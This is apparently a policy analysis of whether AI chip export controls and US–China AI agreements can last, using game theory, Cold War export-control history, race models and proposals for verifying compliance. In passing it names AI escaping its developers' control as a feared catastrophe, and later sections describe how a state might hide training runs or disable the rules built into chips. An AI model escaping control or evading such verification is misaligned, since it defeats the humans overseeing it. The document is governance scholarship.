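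Growth must slow eventually. If Nvidia's data-centre revenue doubled every year for ten years, it would reach about $440 trillion a year, more than three times the current output of the world economy. But slower growth would still support cooperation in the repeated game. Cooperation would be at risk if AI's value fell, or if governments began to expect it to.

AI's growth looks more like a long growth phase than a single good year, which favours restraint. Oil prices rise and fall sharply, so enforcers of oil sanctions are repeatedly tempted by short-term gains, without the prospect of a much more valuable future. On this point alone, AI controls should last longer than oil sanctions.

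Washington both loosened and tightened its chip controls while Nvidia's data-centre revenue doubled, so American policy does not show that AI's growing value strongly affects restraint in either direction.

### What a state gains is harder to measure

Revenue figures measure what companies earn from AI, which can be very different from what AI is worth to a government. A government gets tax revenue and a stronger economy, but it also cares about military power, intelligence and its position relative to rivals, and nobody publishes a figure for those benefits.

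AI's strategic value may not grow at the same rate as its commercial revenue. If a government mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival, and both countries' AI improves equally fast, its position relative to the rival does not change, however much their companies earn. But a new military use could raise AI's strategic value sharply without adding much to anyone's sales.

Political leaders treat AI's strategic value as large. In 2018, Xi Jinping told officials that China must "occupy the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". A 2025 executive order from President Trump promised to sustain American "global AI dominance". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes both as examples of the belief that whoever leads in AI will gain a durable advantage, which Abiri considers mistaken.

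### Would a lead in AI last?

According to Abiri, people who expect a lead to last usually point to three advantages. The leader can afford data centres that competitors cannot, export controls keep the best chips away from its rivals, and customers who build their business around one company's AI find it expensive to switch.

AI itself might also extend a lead. If AI systems can do much of the research needed to improve AI, the developer with the best system will improve fastest. Mowshowitz calls using AI in this way Anthropic's core business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to competitors if the plan fails. Anthropic also warned in the filing that this approach could make its models improve faster than its ability to make them safe.

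Abiri's main evidence against a durable lead is how quickly China caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it fell from 17.5 points to 0.3.

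China made this progress with far fewer resources. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and its companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion for Chinese companies. The gap did not grow despite these advantages, which suggests that money and computing capacity do not guarantee a lasting lead.

Abiri attributes the catching up partly to falling costs. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent $6 million training a model that performed about as well as an American one that cost roughly $100 million, although DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher.

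Knowledge also spreads easily. Developers made almost two-thirds of 2023's large models available to download, and researchers take their experience with them when they change employers or countries. If a state cheated on an agreement, its rivals could therefore copy its methods before it made much use of its lead.

This evidence is limited because the tests cover only models that developers chose to release, and a company or government seeking a decisive lead might keep its best model secret. Gaps on tests such as MMLU also tend to shrink as models approach full marks, even if the models still differ on harder work. China's shortage of computing capacity, taken alone, would suggest a delay of years rather than months.

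The comparisons also end in February 2025, before AI systems did as much AI research as they do now. Suppose one developer builds a system that triples the speed of research, and its nearest rival does the same six months later. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would previously have made in 18, so the same six-month lead becomes a capability gap three times as large. We can't tell from past experience of catching up whether a country could use that gap to do something permanent, such as disabling a rival's computer networks.

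The evidence that leads are short therefore makes a permanent lead seem unlikely, but even a small chance of one may make cheating tempting. In the repeated game, a 3.5% chance was enough to break cooperation when the prize was large, so the chance would have to be very low to remove the temptation.

Even if Abiri is right, a government that wrongly believes a lead would last has the same reason to cheat as it would if the belief were true. If its rival believes the same thing, a single suspicious data centre could end the agreement.

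### Elections, uncertainty and companies

Elections can make a government much less patient than the country it governs. If a president would normally give next year a weight of 0.9, but sees an even chance of losing power before then and does not care what happens after he loses it, his δ is 0.45. That is too low for cooperation in the original example unless payoffs are growing, and most of the benefits of growth would go to his successors. A statutory ban, like the one Congress planned for Blackwells, would reduce this problem. Elections can also encourage enforcement, as the midterms did in 2026.

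Real governments don't know the payoffs either. Suppose an official believes there is a 10% chance that a decisive lead is possible, and that if it is, cheating has a 40% chance of winning it. The combined chance is 4%, so in the example she favours cheating. A colleague who sees only a 5% chance that such a lead is possible, but agrees on the 40%, gets 2% and favours complying. They could disagree for years without finding evidence that settles it.

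A breakthrough could also make an agreement irrelevant, for instance by allowing developers to train powerful models with very few chips. This possibility makes the future benefits of complying less certain and can cancel the effect of growth. In the first example, a state with a δ of 0.45 complies when growth is 20%, but it cheats if it sees more than about a 7% chance each year of such a breakthrough.

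The repeated game also assumes that other states respond to cheating, which they might not do in a denial regime. If the United States relaxed its chip controls, the Netherlands and Japan might keep their equipment controls because they still considered them useful. The United States could then gain from selling chips year after year while still benefiting from its allies' restraint. Growth in AI's value would not discourage it from relaxing its controls, because it would not lose their cooperation by doing so.

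Companies' payoffs differ from the government's. Nvidia did not choose the controls and gets only the security benefits that any American company gets. The government loses if the controls collapse, but a chip seller could gain, because the Chinese market would open permanently. As that market grows, Nvidia has more reason to lobby against the controls, and its future benefit from restraint does not grow to offset this.

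AI developers may want restrictions on their competitors but face a similar problem when the restrictions apply to them. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, so it was willing to accept some delay on its own. But Mowshowitz found that the company would not slow its development more generally unless the rest of the industry did too. With revenue growing 14-fold in a year, it could lose a great deal of business from even a few months' delay, and a competitor that didn't slow down might keep those customers.

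## Does fear of a rival's AI hold a group of enforcing states together?

Fear of China explains American controls on chips and chipmaking tools better than it explains allied controls. The Dutch government says it shares the American concern, but it adopted its controls under American pressure and lobbied against wider ones in 2026. Western controls on exports to the Soviet bloc lasted 45 years, so fear can help sustain a coalition for a long time. But that coalition faced a nearer enemy and had much less trade to lose.

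### What makes a rival frightening

Stephen Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, developed balance-of-threat theory in the 1980s. In an interview for Fletcher Security Review's *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), he explained that states unite against the greatest threat, and that power is only one part of a threat. A powerful state is more frightening if it is nearby, if its forces look suited to conquest, and if it seems to want to overturn the existing order. Walt wanted to explain why most rich countries allied with the United States during the Cold War, even though it was the most powerful state. His teacher Kenneth Waltz had argued that states join forces against whichever state is most powerful. The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States but much closer to West Germany and Japan.

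States that fear the same rival should be willing to lose some trade to keep it weak. If so, they should tighten export controls after a crisis and drop them when the threat ends, and the states nearest the rival should enforce them most strictly. The Cold War controls did tighten after crises, and they ended after the Soviet Union collapsed. But western Europeans were less willing to restrict trade than Americans were, even though they lived closer to the Soviet army.

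Walt also cites the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 as support for his theory, but its members' agreement on sanctions faded after Iraq left Kuwait. The fear that brings a coalition together may fade before its restrictions end.

A cyberattack that used Chinese AI could reach Amsterdam as easily as Tokyo, despite the greater distance, so more countries might feel threatened than if China had only built more warships. But American AI could be used against them just as easily. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, Walt (2026) wrote that nobody should be surprised by how the world was reacting to President Trump's threats. An ally that begins to fear the United States has less reason to help it stay ahead in AI.

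### Fear and money in the early Cold War

The United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in November 1949, soon after the Berlin crisis and the first Soviet atomic bomb. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement with no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Its members agreed unanimously on lists of weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods that they would not sell to communist countries without permission. They rarely quarrelled over weapons, and most disputes concerned industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines.

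The length of the embargo list gives a rough measure of the members' commitment. It grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. American aid to Western Europe fell from nearly $6.3 billion in 1949 to $2.4 billion in 1952. Fear explains the list's growth better than aid does, since the list more than tripled while aid shrank. During the war, the members also restricted trade with China more severely than trade with the Soviet Union, as ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* recounts. They ended this "China differential" in 1957.

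The reasons for the list's later decline are harder to separate. In August 1954, a year after the fighting in Korea stopped, members cut it from 265 items to 170, and by July 1958 it had 118. The threat seemed less urgent, but American influence was also waning. In 1955, Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe exceeded American aid for the first time in the regime's history. European governments that wanted to sell more to the East could now press harder for a shorter list. The counts are estimates, and a single item could cover many products.

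The Battle Act allowed Washington to stop aid to any country that sold restricted goods to the Soviet bloc, but Washington never did so. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat had worked or whether American officials had avoided carrying it out. When officials approved an ally's request for an exception, they had a reason not to cut off its aid.

A shorter list of embargoed goods probably helped CoCom survive. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) judge that the regime worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members had settled on a narrow embargo of militarily significant goods and Washington mostly deferred to its allies. Mastanduno also observed in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (1990) that Americans and Europeans disagreed about how trade with the East affected their security. They could all fear the Soviet army and still disagree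 about whether selling machine tools to it, or to a Soviet factory, made them less safe.

The best evidence that the allies had their own reasons to cooperate comes from the late 1970s. American aid no longer gave Washington leverage by then, but West German and French officials still told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom was useful, and none questioned the ban on selling weapons technology. The allies also had commercial motives. Companies watched foreign competitors for illegal sales and did not want to create new rivals in the Soviet Union. Japan could cite CoCom's list when China asked for ships or aircraft that Japan did not want to sell.

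CoCom's members were enforcing their controls less strictly by then. As relations with Moscow improved, the value of the exceptions they approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, unadjusted for inflation. In 1977 they rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. But American companies also accounted for nearly half of the approved exceptions, partly because they led the world in computers. According to Lind and Mastanduno, as Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too. An ally could reasonably wonder how dangerous a sale was if the most worried government kept approving similar ones.

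### A gas pipeline and quieter submarines

When Poland's communist government declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, and extended them to European companies helping to build a pipeline for Soviet gas. It claimed authority over foreign goods containing American technology. European governments had agreed to a strategic embargo but did not accept that it covered their gas supply.

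The dispute of 1982 shows why proximity can weaken a coalition. Western Europe's closeness to the Soviet Union exposed it to the Soviet army but also gave it access to Soviet gas. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *US Tech Export Controls on China* notes that American officials dismissed serious worries about unemployment in France and elsewhere. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of President Reagan, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and honour their contracts, and the companies did so. Neither the allies' own fear nor American pressure had secured their cooperation.

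One member's cheating could also tempt others to cheat. In 1987, American analysts found that Soviet submarines had become much quieter and harder to track. Investigators traced the submarines' improved propellers to milling machines sold by Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar machines. France defended its sale partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well". Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine for three years, and Japan lengthened the prison terms for breaking its export laws. Because the harm was visible and shared by the whole alliance, the case revived enforcement where general warnings about technology had not.

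CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many of the same governments, along with Russia, joined its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in 1996. Wassenaar has no named target, and each member decides for itself what to sell. The companies and their products had not changed much in those few years, so governments most likely stopped submitting their exports to each other for approval because they had lost their common enemy.

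Governments can keep enforcing a control they believe is leaky while they still fear its target. CoCom's members kept the regime going despite its leaks, though historians disagree about how well it worked. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", despite constant complaints about enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno are more doubtful, citing a US Defense Department estimate that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s.

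### Why the Netherlands and Japan joined the chip controls

The Dutch government first stopped ASML from selling an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China in 2019, at the last minute and under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese manufacturers turned to older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. After imposing its own controls in October 2022, Washington pressed its allies to restrict some of these machines too. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment took effect in July 2023, and Dutch controls on certain DUV machines followed on 1 September. Chinese companies stockpiled equipment in the months between the American and allied announcements. CoCom had avoided this problem because its decisions bound every member at the same time.

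The Dutch trade minister at the time cited national security, but her letter to parliament named neither China nor ASML. A former member of the Biden administration told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed only "under significant duress". The unspoken threat was that the United States would extend its own controls to Dutch machines, as it had tried to do with European pipeline equipment in 1982.

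Later Dutch decisions are ambiguous. In September 2024, Trade Minister Reinette Klever extended the licensing rules and said this was "for reasons of security", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). But the United States already regulated the two ASML tools in question, as Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) explains, and ASML expected no effect on its earnings. The decision moved the licensing from Washington to The Hague and gave up little trade. The Dutch widened their controls again in April 2025 to cover some measuring and inspection equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* reports that these rules closely followed American policy.

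The evidence of Dutch fear would be much stronger if the Netherlands had adopted a restriction that cost Dutch companies sales and that Washington had not asked for. None of these decisions clearly meets both conditions. But pressure from Washington does not prove that the Netherlands was unafraid. A government that wants to restrict exports but also fears Chinese retaliation may be glad to appear to have no choice, as Japan was when it used CoCom's list as cover.

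The main suppliers have different reasons to fear China. The table draws on Lind and Mastanduno, and describes the position in 2025.

| Supplier | How China threatens it | What it could lose by enforcing | What it had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Past wars and a territorial dispute | Trade with its largest partner | Adopted equipment controls without naming China, but resisted controls on chemicals |
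| South Korea | Risk of retaliation or of being drawn into a US–China war | Trade with its largest partner, and its chip factories in China | Passed no matching law, though its companies followed American rules |
| Netherlands | No direct military threat | A large share of ASML's sales | Adopted equipment controls under pressure |

Japan fits Walt's theory fairly well, but South Korea does not. South Korea lies close to China, which makes a Chinese threat more serious but also gives Beijing more ways to punish it. China has told South Korean companies not to send American military contractors equipment containing Chinese rare earths. Taiwan, which China threatens most directly, also worries about antagonising Beijing. Russia is the more immediate danger for the Dutch. NATO's growing concern about China comes largely from Chinese support for Russia's war in Ukraine, so a peace settlement might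 weaken Dutch support for chip controls even if China's AI kept improving.

Trade is the largest difference from the Cold War. The Warsaw Pact made up at most 10% of CoCom members' overall trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The chairman of the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix said of leaving the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover." These governments would have to be much more afraid than their Cold War predecessors were to make a comparable sacrifice.

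### Does the MATCH Act show shared fear?

Congressional leaders put the MATCH Act into the defence bill in December 2026 because they thought allied controls were too weak. The Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials could not do the same. As introduced in April, the bill gave allies 150 days to match the American restrictions. If they refused, Washington would extend its rules to their companies (Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*). The December version kept this sequence, Eastland reports, and would affect Japan's Tokyo Electron as well as ASML.

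The Dutch government firmly opposed the MATCH Act without rejecting export controls as such. In written answers to parliament that May, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands broadly shared its partners' worries about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology (*Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2026). He said that Dutch controls did not single out any country and that officials judged each licence application on its merits. Under the MATCH Act, officials would instead have to presume refusal for China. In June he lobbied Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress, a visit he called "exceptional" (The Star, *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*, 2026). He told reporters that "cooperation by force" would be undesirable (Euronext, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). By November, the Dutch foreign ministry was calling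 the bill's reach into Dutch law "unacceptable".

IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that China provided 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or almost €11 billion. The company had expected that share to fall to 20% that year, so its similar forecast for 2026 deserves some caution. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a complete servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. At 2025 levels, the lost revenue would be up to €4.9 billion, several times the usual estimate of $1 billion to $1.5 billion for Chinese servicing income. Dassen's figure may include sales of new machines that customers would not buy without a promise of maintenance. The December bill only required American permission for servicing, so the actual loss could be much smaller.

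If the allies shared Washington's fear to the same degree, Congress would have little need for a deadline and a threat. Governments that share a fear may still want someone else to lose the business, though, especially when their companies compete. Nikon of Japan also makes DUV machines, so the Dutch might reasonably refuse to restrict ASML unless Japan restricted Nikon. A common rule with penalties could give both countries what they wanted. But a government in that position would ask for a rule that bound everyone, and the Netherlands asked Congress to drop this one.

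Congress also had commercial motives. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says the bill's stated aim was to close gaps that let China buy foreign tools and that put American producers at a disadvantage. Representative John Moolenaar argued that the Netherlands and the United States shared a security interest, but the danger he described was that China would build its own industry and push ASML out of the market. Germany and France had a similar fear in the 1970s about creating Soviet competitors. This fear could keep ASML careful about its best technology, but it gives the company no reason to stop selling older machines before a Chinese competitor appears.

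American behaviour made the security case harder to accept. European politicians complained that Washington wanted to restrict ASML after allowing Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China. Nvidia's halt in November weakened that complaint, though the Commerce Department's rules still permitted the sales. As with CoCom's exceptions, allies consider the most worried state's own exports as well as its statements.

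American pressure may work better than it did in 1982, because almost every chip factory and advanced machine relies on some American technology. But it could weaken over time. After Washington tightened its satellite rules, foreign companies removed American parts, and the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005. China has also adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions, so one government could punish ASML for obeying the other.

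### States with less to fear and more to sell

Malaysia does not expect to lead in frontier AI. It will probably buy or rent systems developed by others whether the leader is American or Chinese, so it gains less than the United States does from slowing China. It also earns money by hosting data centres where Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips. China is close enough to frighten Malaysia, but renting out one more data centre does not noticeably change how much harm China could do to Malaysia.

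Suppose delaying Chinese AI by a year would be worth $20 billion to the United States and $1 billion to Malaysia, and that strict Malaysian enforcement would achieve a tenth of that delay. Enforcement would be worth $2 billion to the United States but only $100 million to Malaysia. If it cost Malaysia $500 million in lost business, Malaysia would refuse because enforcing would leave it $400 million worse off, even though the two countries together would gain $1.6 billion.

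Washington could change Malaysia's decision by paying it more than $400 million, in money or access to chips, or by threatening a penalty above that amount. American aid to Europe after the Second World War worked in a similar way to such a payment, while the November 2026 rule on remote access relies on threatened penalties. A payment gives the host a continuing reason to cooperate, though a threat costs less if the host believes it. But Washington may hesitate to damage trade with a country it also wants as a partner against China.

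One frightened state can therefore hold a coalition together if it is rich or powerful enough, but its partners' commitment then depends on its own. If a new American president valued the delay at $3 billion, Malaysia's contribution would be worth $300 million to Washington, less than the $400 million needed to secure it. Malaysia would then stop enforcing, even though its own fear and losses had not changed. The chip coalition has this weakness because most of the fear, as well as most of the pressure, comes from the United States. When Washington relaxed its controls in 2025, its partners had little reason to keep losing business for its sake.

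Payments cannot easily make up for what partners lose under a broad list of controls. As Washington restricts more products, those losses grow, and the added products have less to do with the dangers everyone recognises. By December 2024, American controls had expanded to include high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment. CoCom's narrow embargo of the 1960s is difficult to copy for AI, because the same chip can run an online shop or help design a weapon.

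### When fear is a reason to sell

People who fear China's AI can also argue for selling China chips. The strongest version of this argument is that exports preserve American control, because Washington could cut China off in a crisis if its AI were built on American hardware and software. A ban, on this view, uses up that leverage immediately and gives Huawei the income to make later bans useless. Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" was a crude version of the same idea.

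The Soviet experience gives this argument some support. Lind and Mastanduno cite research on the Soviet chemical industry, where an influx of Western equipment led to continuing dependence instead of self-sufficiency. Soviet chipmakers had a similar problem, because by the time they had copied a Western factory, Western companies had moved on to newer technology.

But the Soviet economy gave managers little reward for innovation, and they mostly traded with other backward producers. Chinese companies have been much better at learning from what they buy. They built their solar and battery industries partly on foreign expertise, and now account for 80% of the world's exports of solar cells and supply 80% of its lithium-ion batteries. When Washington cut off Huawei, the company designed its network equipment around older chips and developed its own operating system. A frightened buyer also tries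 to escape dependence, and Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that it understands the American plan.

Buyers depend on ASML for longer after a sale than they do on Nvidia. According to IO+, a factory's output of usable chips would decline within 12 to 18 months if its DUV machines went without maintenance. A chip that Nvidia has already delivered needs much less from its maker. Fear could therefore justify restricting advanced chips while continuing to service older machines, so that the enforcing states can still threaten to stop the maintenance. That threat has limited value, though, because China would use the serviced machines to make chips in the meantime, and carrying out the threat would end the dependence.

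The choice between selling chips to China and banning sales depends heavily on how much faster a ban would make Chinese suppliers grow. Suppose China would start with 100 units of compute if America allowed sales and 50 if America banned them, and that its supply would grow by 15% a year with sales. If a ban raised that growth to 40%, China would have more compute under the ban than with sales after about three and a half years. If a ban raised it only to 25%, China would have less compute under the ban for more than eight years. Beijing already wanted to replace Nvidia when Washington allowed sales, so the extra growth from a ban is probably towards the lower end.

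Officials who agree on these numbers could still disagree about the policy. One who expects AI to become militarily decisive within three years should favour denial in both cases, while one who expects a rivalry lasting decades might favour selling, even though they may fear China just as much.

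## Would fear of a rival hold or break an agreement that the rival has joined?

Fear could hold the agreement together or break it, because governments can fear advanced AI for two reasons. They may fear that a rival will get it first and use it to dominate them. They may also fear that it will cause a catastrophe no matter who builds it, for example by escaping its developers' control or helping terrorists make a biological weapon.

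When controls are meant to deny a rival AI, fear of that rival is a reason to enforce them. If the rival has joined an agreement that restrains both sides, the same fear gives a government reason to police the rival closely, but also to prepare secretly for a race in case the rival is doing the same. Fear of catastrophe gives both sides a reason to keep the agreement, provided each believes that its own AI could cause one. A government that trusts its own engineers but not its rival's may decide that it must win the race to prevent a catastrophe.

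### Weighing victory against catastrophe

A state that cheats improves its chance of winning but makes a catastrophe more likely, because developers in a race take more risks. It gains from cheating only if the added chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning, exceeds the added chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would do.

Suppose cheating adds 10 percentage points to a state's chance of winning a prize worth 100, and 2 points to the chance of a catastrophe that would do it 1,000 in harm. The expected gain is 0.1 × 100, or 10, and the expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20, so the state stays in the agreement. If the prize rises to 300, the expected gain becomes 30 and the state leaves. If the harm from a catastrophe also triples, the expected loss becomes 60 and the state stays. More powerful AI therefore threatens an agreement only if the value governments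 place on winning grows faster than their fear of a catastrophe.

Aarne and Petrie make a similar comparison in their model of an agreement policed through secure chips, where complying is worth 1. A state that cheats first can expect *W*(1 − *p*)*v*, where *W* is the value of winning, *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *v* is the cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The state complies while this product is below 1. Even a state that is certain to win will comply if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*W*. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/*W*, which is correct only when *W* is 2.) If winning is worth 1.5, a state that puts the chance of catastrophe above one in three has no reason to race.

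Aarne and Petrie based their 10% chance of catastrophe on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They used a higher figure because the survey allowed for international cooperation and left out lesser disasters, such as a war between great powers. But an agreement depends on what presidents and generals believe, and they may be much less worried than the researchers.

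### What suspicion does

The comparison so far assumes that the rival is complying. A state that suspects otherwise must also consider what happens if it keeps the rules while its rival breaks them. The table extends Aarne and Petrie's example to cover that case. Winning is worth 1.5, a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, and whoever cheats first has a 70% chance of winning. If both cheat at once, each has an even chance.

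| This state's choice | Its payoff if the rival complies | Its payoff if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 1 | 0.41 |
| Cheat | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Both states do best when both comply, but a state that sees more than about a 17% chance that the other is cheating does better to cheat as well. If the first cheater's chance of winning were only 60%, that threshold would rise to 58%. Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

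Fear of losing can discourage a state from starting a race it might lose, but it also makes the state more anxious not to be the last to join one. Aarne and Petrie treat defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, though they acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, a state that cheated on a compliant rival could expect about 1.03, slightly more than it gets by complying, so it would start a race even if it didn't suspect its rival of cheating.

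A state has more reason to race if it is confident in its own safety work. If the state in the table thought its own programme had only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, cheating on a compliant rival would be worth almost exactly as much as complying. Very little suspicion would then end the agreement.

### Can knowing more about a rival be dangerous?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a race without any agreement in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

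A team gets 1 if it wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. With no enmity, a team does not mind who wins and has no reason to cut corners, but with complete enmity, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger. They also found, to their surprise, that information can increase it. Take two teams with complete enmity and a maximum skill of 2:

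- If neither team knows any skill level, including its own, both choose full safety and there is no disaster.
- If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses a safety level equal to half its skill, and the average chance of disaster is 33%.
- If both teams know both skill levels, the average chance of disaster is about 42%.

In the last case, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it is ahead by 1 or more, it can take every precaution and still win. If it is ahead by 0.2, it has to cut its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Teams that don't know how close the race is can't match their precautions to their lead.

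These results depend on the strong assumptions that the winner takes everything, each team chooses its safety level only once, and any added safety slows development. The teams also can't make an agreement or respond to each other's choices, as real governments could. Real governments would probably be less cautious than the model's uninformed teams, because a government that knows little about its rival may assume the worst.

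The finding still matters for the design of inspections. In the model, the dangerous information is how strong each team is. Inspectors need to know whether a state is obeying a limit, but an inspector who counts a country's chips to check this also learns something about its strength. If the count shows that the two countries are almost level, each may decide that a small violation would put it ahead. Inspections that confirm compliance without revealing much about capability would avoid some of this risk.

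### What verification changes

Good verification makes each state less suspicious of the other and shortens the head start a cheater gets before anyone notices. Both help the states in the table stay in their agreement.

Scher and Thiergart examined how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. Finding out what the chips are being used for is harder. A data centre could log its work and let inspectors re-run a sample of it, but the inspectors would need a computing facility that both governments trusted with their secrets.

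A more promising method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. Developers could still use them to answer users' questions, but could not efficiently use them as part of a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see the developer's code, so they would learn relatively little about the developer's AI.

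A determined government could try to hide a training run by spreading it across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore thought inspectors might have to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips, about half the size that satellites can reliably find. Most of the verification methods they reviewed also need years of research, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely heavily on visits, interviews and whistleblowers.

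Governments have resisted such visits before. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, spy planes and other intelligence instead. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos but not to tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model. Companies may object too. American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, and AI developers would have the same fear.

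Enforcement fatigue would probably affect the inspections first. They would be expensive and intrusive, and if the agreement worked, they would rarely find anything. A government could cut them back without renouncing the agreement, but this would slow detection and could make the agreement fragile before anyone had broken it. In the example, if slower detection raised the first cheater's chance of winning from 60% to 70%, the suspicion each state could tolerate would fall from 58% to 17%.

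### Leaving suddenly

Verification does not physically stop a state from cheating. Aarne and Petrie compare two uses for their proposed chips, which could either just report what they were doing or block forbidden work. If the chips could block work, all or most of the participating governments would have to approve any change to the rules built into them.

States may find it easier to leave an agreement suddenly if the chips only report, because nothing stops a government from starting a forbidden training run. But its rival could start one too as soon as it noticed, so the first state would gain little. Rules built into the chips would prevent this quick response. If a state secretly found a way to disable the rules on its own chips, it could get ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore thought that an agreement based on verification would probably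 be more stable.

This argument has two problems. First, if the agreement broke down, both states would have large stocks of unrestricted chips and could immediately begin a very fast and dangerous race. Aarne and Petrie note that this prospect could deter cheating, but it would make any mistake much worse. Second, the argument fails if a state could do something decisive before its rival responded. Under near-continuous monitoring, a state might have only a few hours, and Aarne and Petrie did not find it plausible that it could act decisively in that time. But they were writing in April 2025, before officials became alarmed about AI systems that could break into large numbers of computer networks.

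An agreement would also have to survive honest errors and small violations. If inspectors found an undeclared data centre, the rival would wonder how many others existed, and the offending state might have to accept more intrusive inspections for a time to restore trust. A government could also hide chips and claim to have lost them. If chips needed a regularly renewed licence to operate, the other members could refuse to renew the licences of the missing ones. A state that had told the truth would lose nothing by agreeing to this.

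### Enforcing limits on everyone else

Two rivals that restrain themselves will not want a third country to overtake them. In the race model, having more teams is dangerous even when nobody has any information. If four teams compete instead of two, each chooses only half of full safety.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would address this by copying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose Article III allows exports of nuclear material and equipment only to countries that accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under Belfield's plan, an International AI Agency would set the safeguards that chip importers had to accept. Members could begin by collecting sales reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would later audit suppliers and require chips to have features such as location checks.

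Belfield expected the agency to start with American allies and without China, because Washington and Beijing distrust each other, Beijing objects to the existing chip controls, and the allies fear Chinese espionage. In its early years the agreement would therefore be another denial regime, but China could qualify for chips by accepting safeguards and outside verification, which the October 2022 controls do not allow.

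Access to chips works as a reward only if the rival wants them and has no easier way to get them. Belfield argued that the reward would last because chips soon become outdated and buyers have to keep coming back. Events in 2026 weakened both conditions. Washington allowed H200 sales without asking China to accept any safeguards on its AI, and Beijing kept most of the chips out anyway. After the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China might value Blackwells or Rubins more, but Congress was preparing to ban those chips.

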